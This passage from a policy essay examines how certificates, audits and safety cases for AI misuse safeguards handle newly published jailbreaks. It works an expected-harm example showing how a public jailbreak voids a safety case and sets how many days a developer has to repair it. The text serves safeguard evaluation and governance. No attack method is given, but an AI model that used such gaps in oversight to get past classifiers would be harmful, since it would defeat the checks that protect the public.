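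Retesting after every change would burden a vendor that retrains its detector each month, and it could delay urgent repairs. Under EUCC, a vendor can have its procedure for making and distributing patches certified along with the product. It can then release a patch for a critical vulnerability immediately, as long as it sends the patch to the laboratory within five working days. For a detector, the laboratory could approve a retraining procedure that tests each new version against a fixed set of old attacks and a limit on false alarms. The vendor would run these tests before each update, and the laboratory would repeat them afterwards.

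### Certificates and audits for AI

The EU AI Act's rules on when to repeat an assessment have the same gap as FIDO's policy. Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, a company must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Many companies can do this themselves. When an outside body issues a certificate, the Act's original 2024 text limits its validity to four or five years, depending on the type of system.

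The company has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that it didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A new attack doesn't count because it doesn't change the system. The Act instead deals with new attacks through a separate duty to monitor products after sale and correct any that no longer comply. Companies can retrain their systems without a new assessment if they planned and documented the changes in advance.

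These rules do not apply yet because a July 2026 law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed to demonstrate compliance weren't ready, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

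The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) comes closer to a rule about new attacks. It is voluntary and applies to companies whose models can do many kinds of task, including the chatbots that misuse classifiers protect. For the most powerful models, a company that signs must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that explanation. It must update its report to the EU's AI Office if something materially undermines the explanation, such as a serious incident or evidence that its evaluations were misleading. A published universal jailbreak could require an update even if the model had not changed. The company would be the first to judge whether it did, as the holder of an EUCC certificate would.

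The code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, but it exempts a model whose capabilities and access to tools have stayed the same. The exemption saves paperwork, but it also means that the six-month schedule doesn't require a company to reassess an old model when only the attackers have improved.

Private schemes can set stricter schedules. AIUC-1, which certifies AI agents, requires periodic retesting. This protects buyers more if the testers use new attacks each time, because an unchanged agent that passed a fixed list of attacks will probably pass it again.

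Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies in the United States, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month, to carry out a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards, and the first audits may be hard to compare. If a standard covers only whether a company has a safety team and written procedures, audits could also fail to check whether its classifiers still work.

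### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

Unlike a pass or fail result, a safety case shows which assumptions its conclusion depends on, because its author has to write out the argument that a system is acceptably safe and attach evidence to each step. When something changes, a reviewer can look for the step it affects.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) describes a process in which developers first state what their safeguards must achieve and which safeguards they will use. They then collect evidence that these are sufficient, plan how to keep checking them after release, and justify their overall conclusion.

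*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer feeds that estimate into a model of how far the effort would deter people from misusing the AI, and so how much harm to expect. A much simplified version is:

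expected harm per year = N × q × u × H

Here N is the number of people who want to misuse the model in a given year, q is the share of them willing and able to get past the safeguards, u is how much the model's help raises each person's chance of success, and H is the harm from one successful crime.

Suppose 1,000 people a year would like to use a model for a cyberattack that causes $10 million of damage, and the model's help would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point. The red team needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak, and the developer estimates that only 2% of the 1,000 would make that effort. Expected harm is then 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $2 million a year. If the developer's limit is $5 million, the case succeeds.

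Suppose somebody then posts a working jailbreak online. An attacker no longer needs 40 hours, because copying the jailbreak takes ten minutes. The estimate of q assumed 40 hours, so it no longer holds either. If 60% of would-be attackers will spend ten minutes, expected harm rises to $60 million a year. The original conclusion no longer follows, even though the model hasn't changed and the red team's measurement was accurate.

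The developer can still stay under its limit by repairing the classifier quickly. If the jailbreak works for d days in a year, expected harm in millions of dollars is:

2 + 58 × d/365

This reaches 5 when d is about 19. The safety case therefore lapses if easy jailbreaks remain usable for more than about 19 days a year in total. With two such jailbreaks a year, the developer would have about nine days to deal with each.

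If a more capable successor doubled the help that each attacker got, expected harm without any public jailbreak would be $4 million, still under the limit. But the developer could then tolerate an easy jailbreak for only about three days a year. A certificate that recorded only the 40 hours would look the same for both models.

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes connecting the claims in a safety case to measurements that the developer keeps updating, so that a bad reading prompts a review of the claims that depend on it. For a detector, the developer could track how long testers take to find a jailbreak and how many days each one has worked. These measurements would miss jailbreaks that users keep secret, so the developer would still need people to search for new ones.

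Estimates about attackers are much less certain than estimates about classifiers. A red team can measure how many hours it spends, but nobody has a reliable count of the people who would misuse a model if misuse were easy. If the true figure in the example were 3,000 instead of 1,000, expected harm would exceed the limit before anyone posted a jailbreak. A developer that wants to release a model can also choose estimates that favor release, so outside reviewers need to see the estimates and how changing them would affect the conclusion.

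OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. Those are sensible times for a review, but they depend on the company's schedule, and a jailbreak can appear on any day after release. To account for later jailbreaks, the safety case for a released model would have to list the findings that would reopen it.

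### Minimum standard or false assurance

FIDO's list supports the case for fixed certificates. A bank with no laboratory of its own can see that outside testers attacked each product under published rules. It can also tell some of the products apart by their results. The difference between 22 successful attacks on Aware and 19 on Veriff could easily be due to chance, but the difference between none on iProov and 37 on Candour could not, although different laboratories tested those two and one may have been better at making fakes. Without any certificate, the bank would have to compare vendors' own claims, and each vendor could choose the attacks that suited it.

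Updating the attacks in the test makes results harder to compare. Keeping a fixed core of old attacks and reporting results on new ones separately would keep the core results comparable and show which products are falling behind.

Critics worry that buyers will treat a certificate as a reason to drop other defences, and French rules allow this. According to LSTI, a bank that uses a certified identity service can skip certain extra precautions with a new customer, such as requiring a first payment from an existing account in the EU. The exemption makes sense while the service stops impostors about as well as a face-to-face check. Once a new attack gets through, however, the bank has given up a precaution that might have exposed the fraud. PVID partly compensates by requiring a human operator to approve each identity check, but a good deepfake may fool the operator too.

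Certificates can also help attackers. FIDO's entry for Veriff names the software version and the two phones the laboratory tested it on, an iPhone 16 and a Samsung Galaxy S25, so a criminal could reasonably start with a different phone. The improved iBeta certificate would help criminals even more because it would list what wasn't tested. But buyers need the same details to know whether a result applies to them, and a persistent attacker can find the gaps by trial and error. A certificate can also list an attack as not covered without explaining how to carry it out.

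If a bank's only certified supplier lost its certificate overnight, the bank might have to stop opening accounts online, so a certifier may hesitate to revoke one. ANSSI's *Processus de certification d’un service* (2021) offers intermediate steps. ANSSI gives each certified service a colour and updates it as the service or the state of the art changes. Green services are suitable for new customers. Existing customers can keep using an orange service, but ANSSI no longer recommends it to new ones. Red means that customers should start to replace the service, and black means that it has lost its certificate. Green, orange and red services all still satisfy the law, so ANSSI can warn buyers about a new attack without forcing banks that depend on the service to stop opening accounts online.
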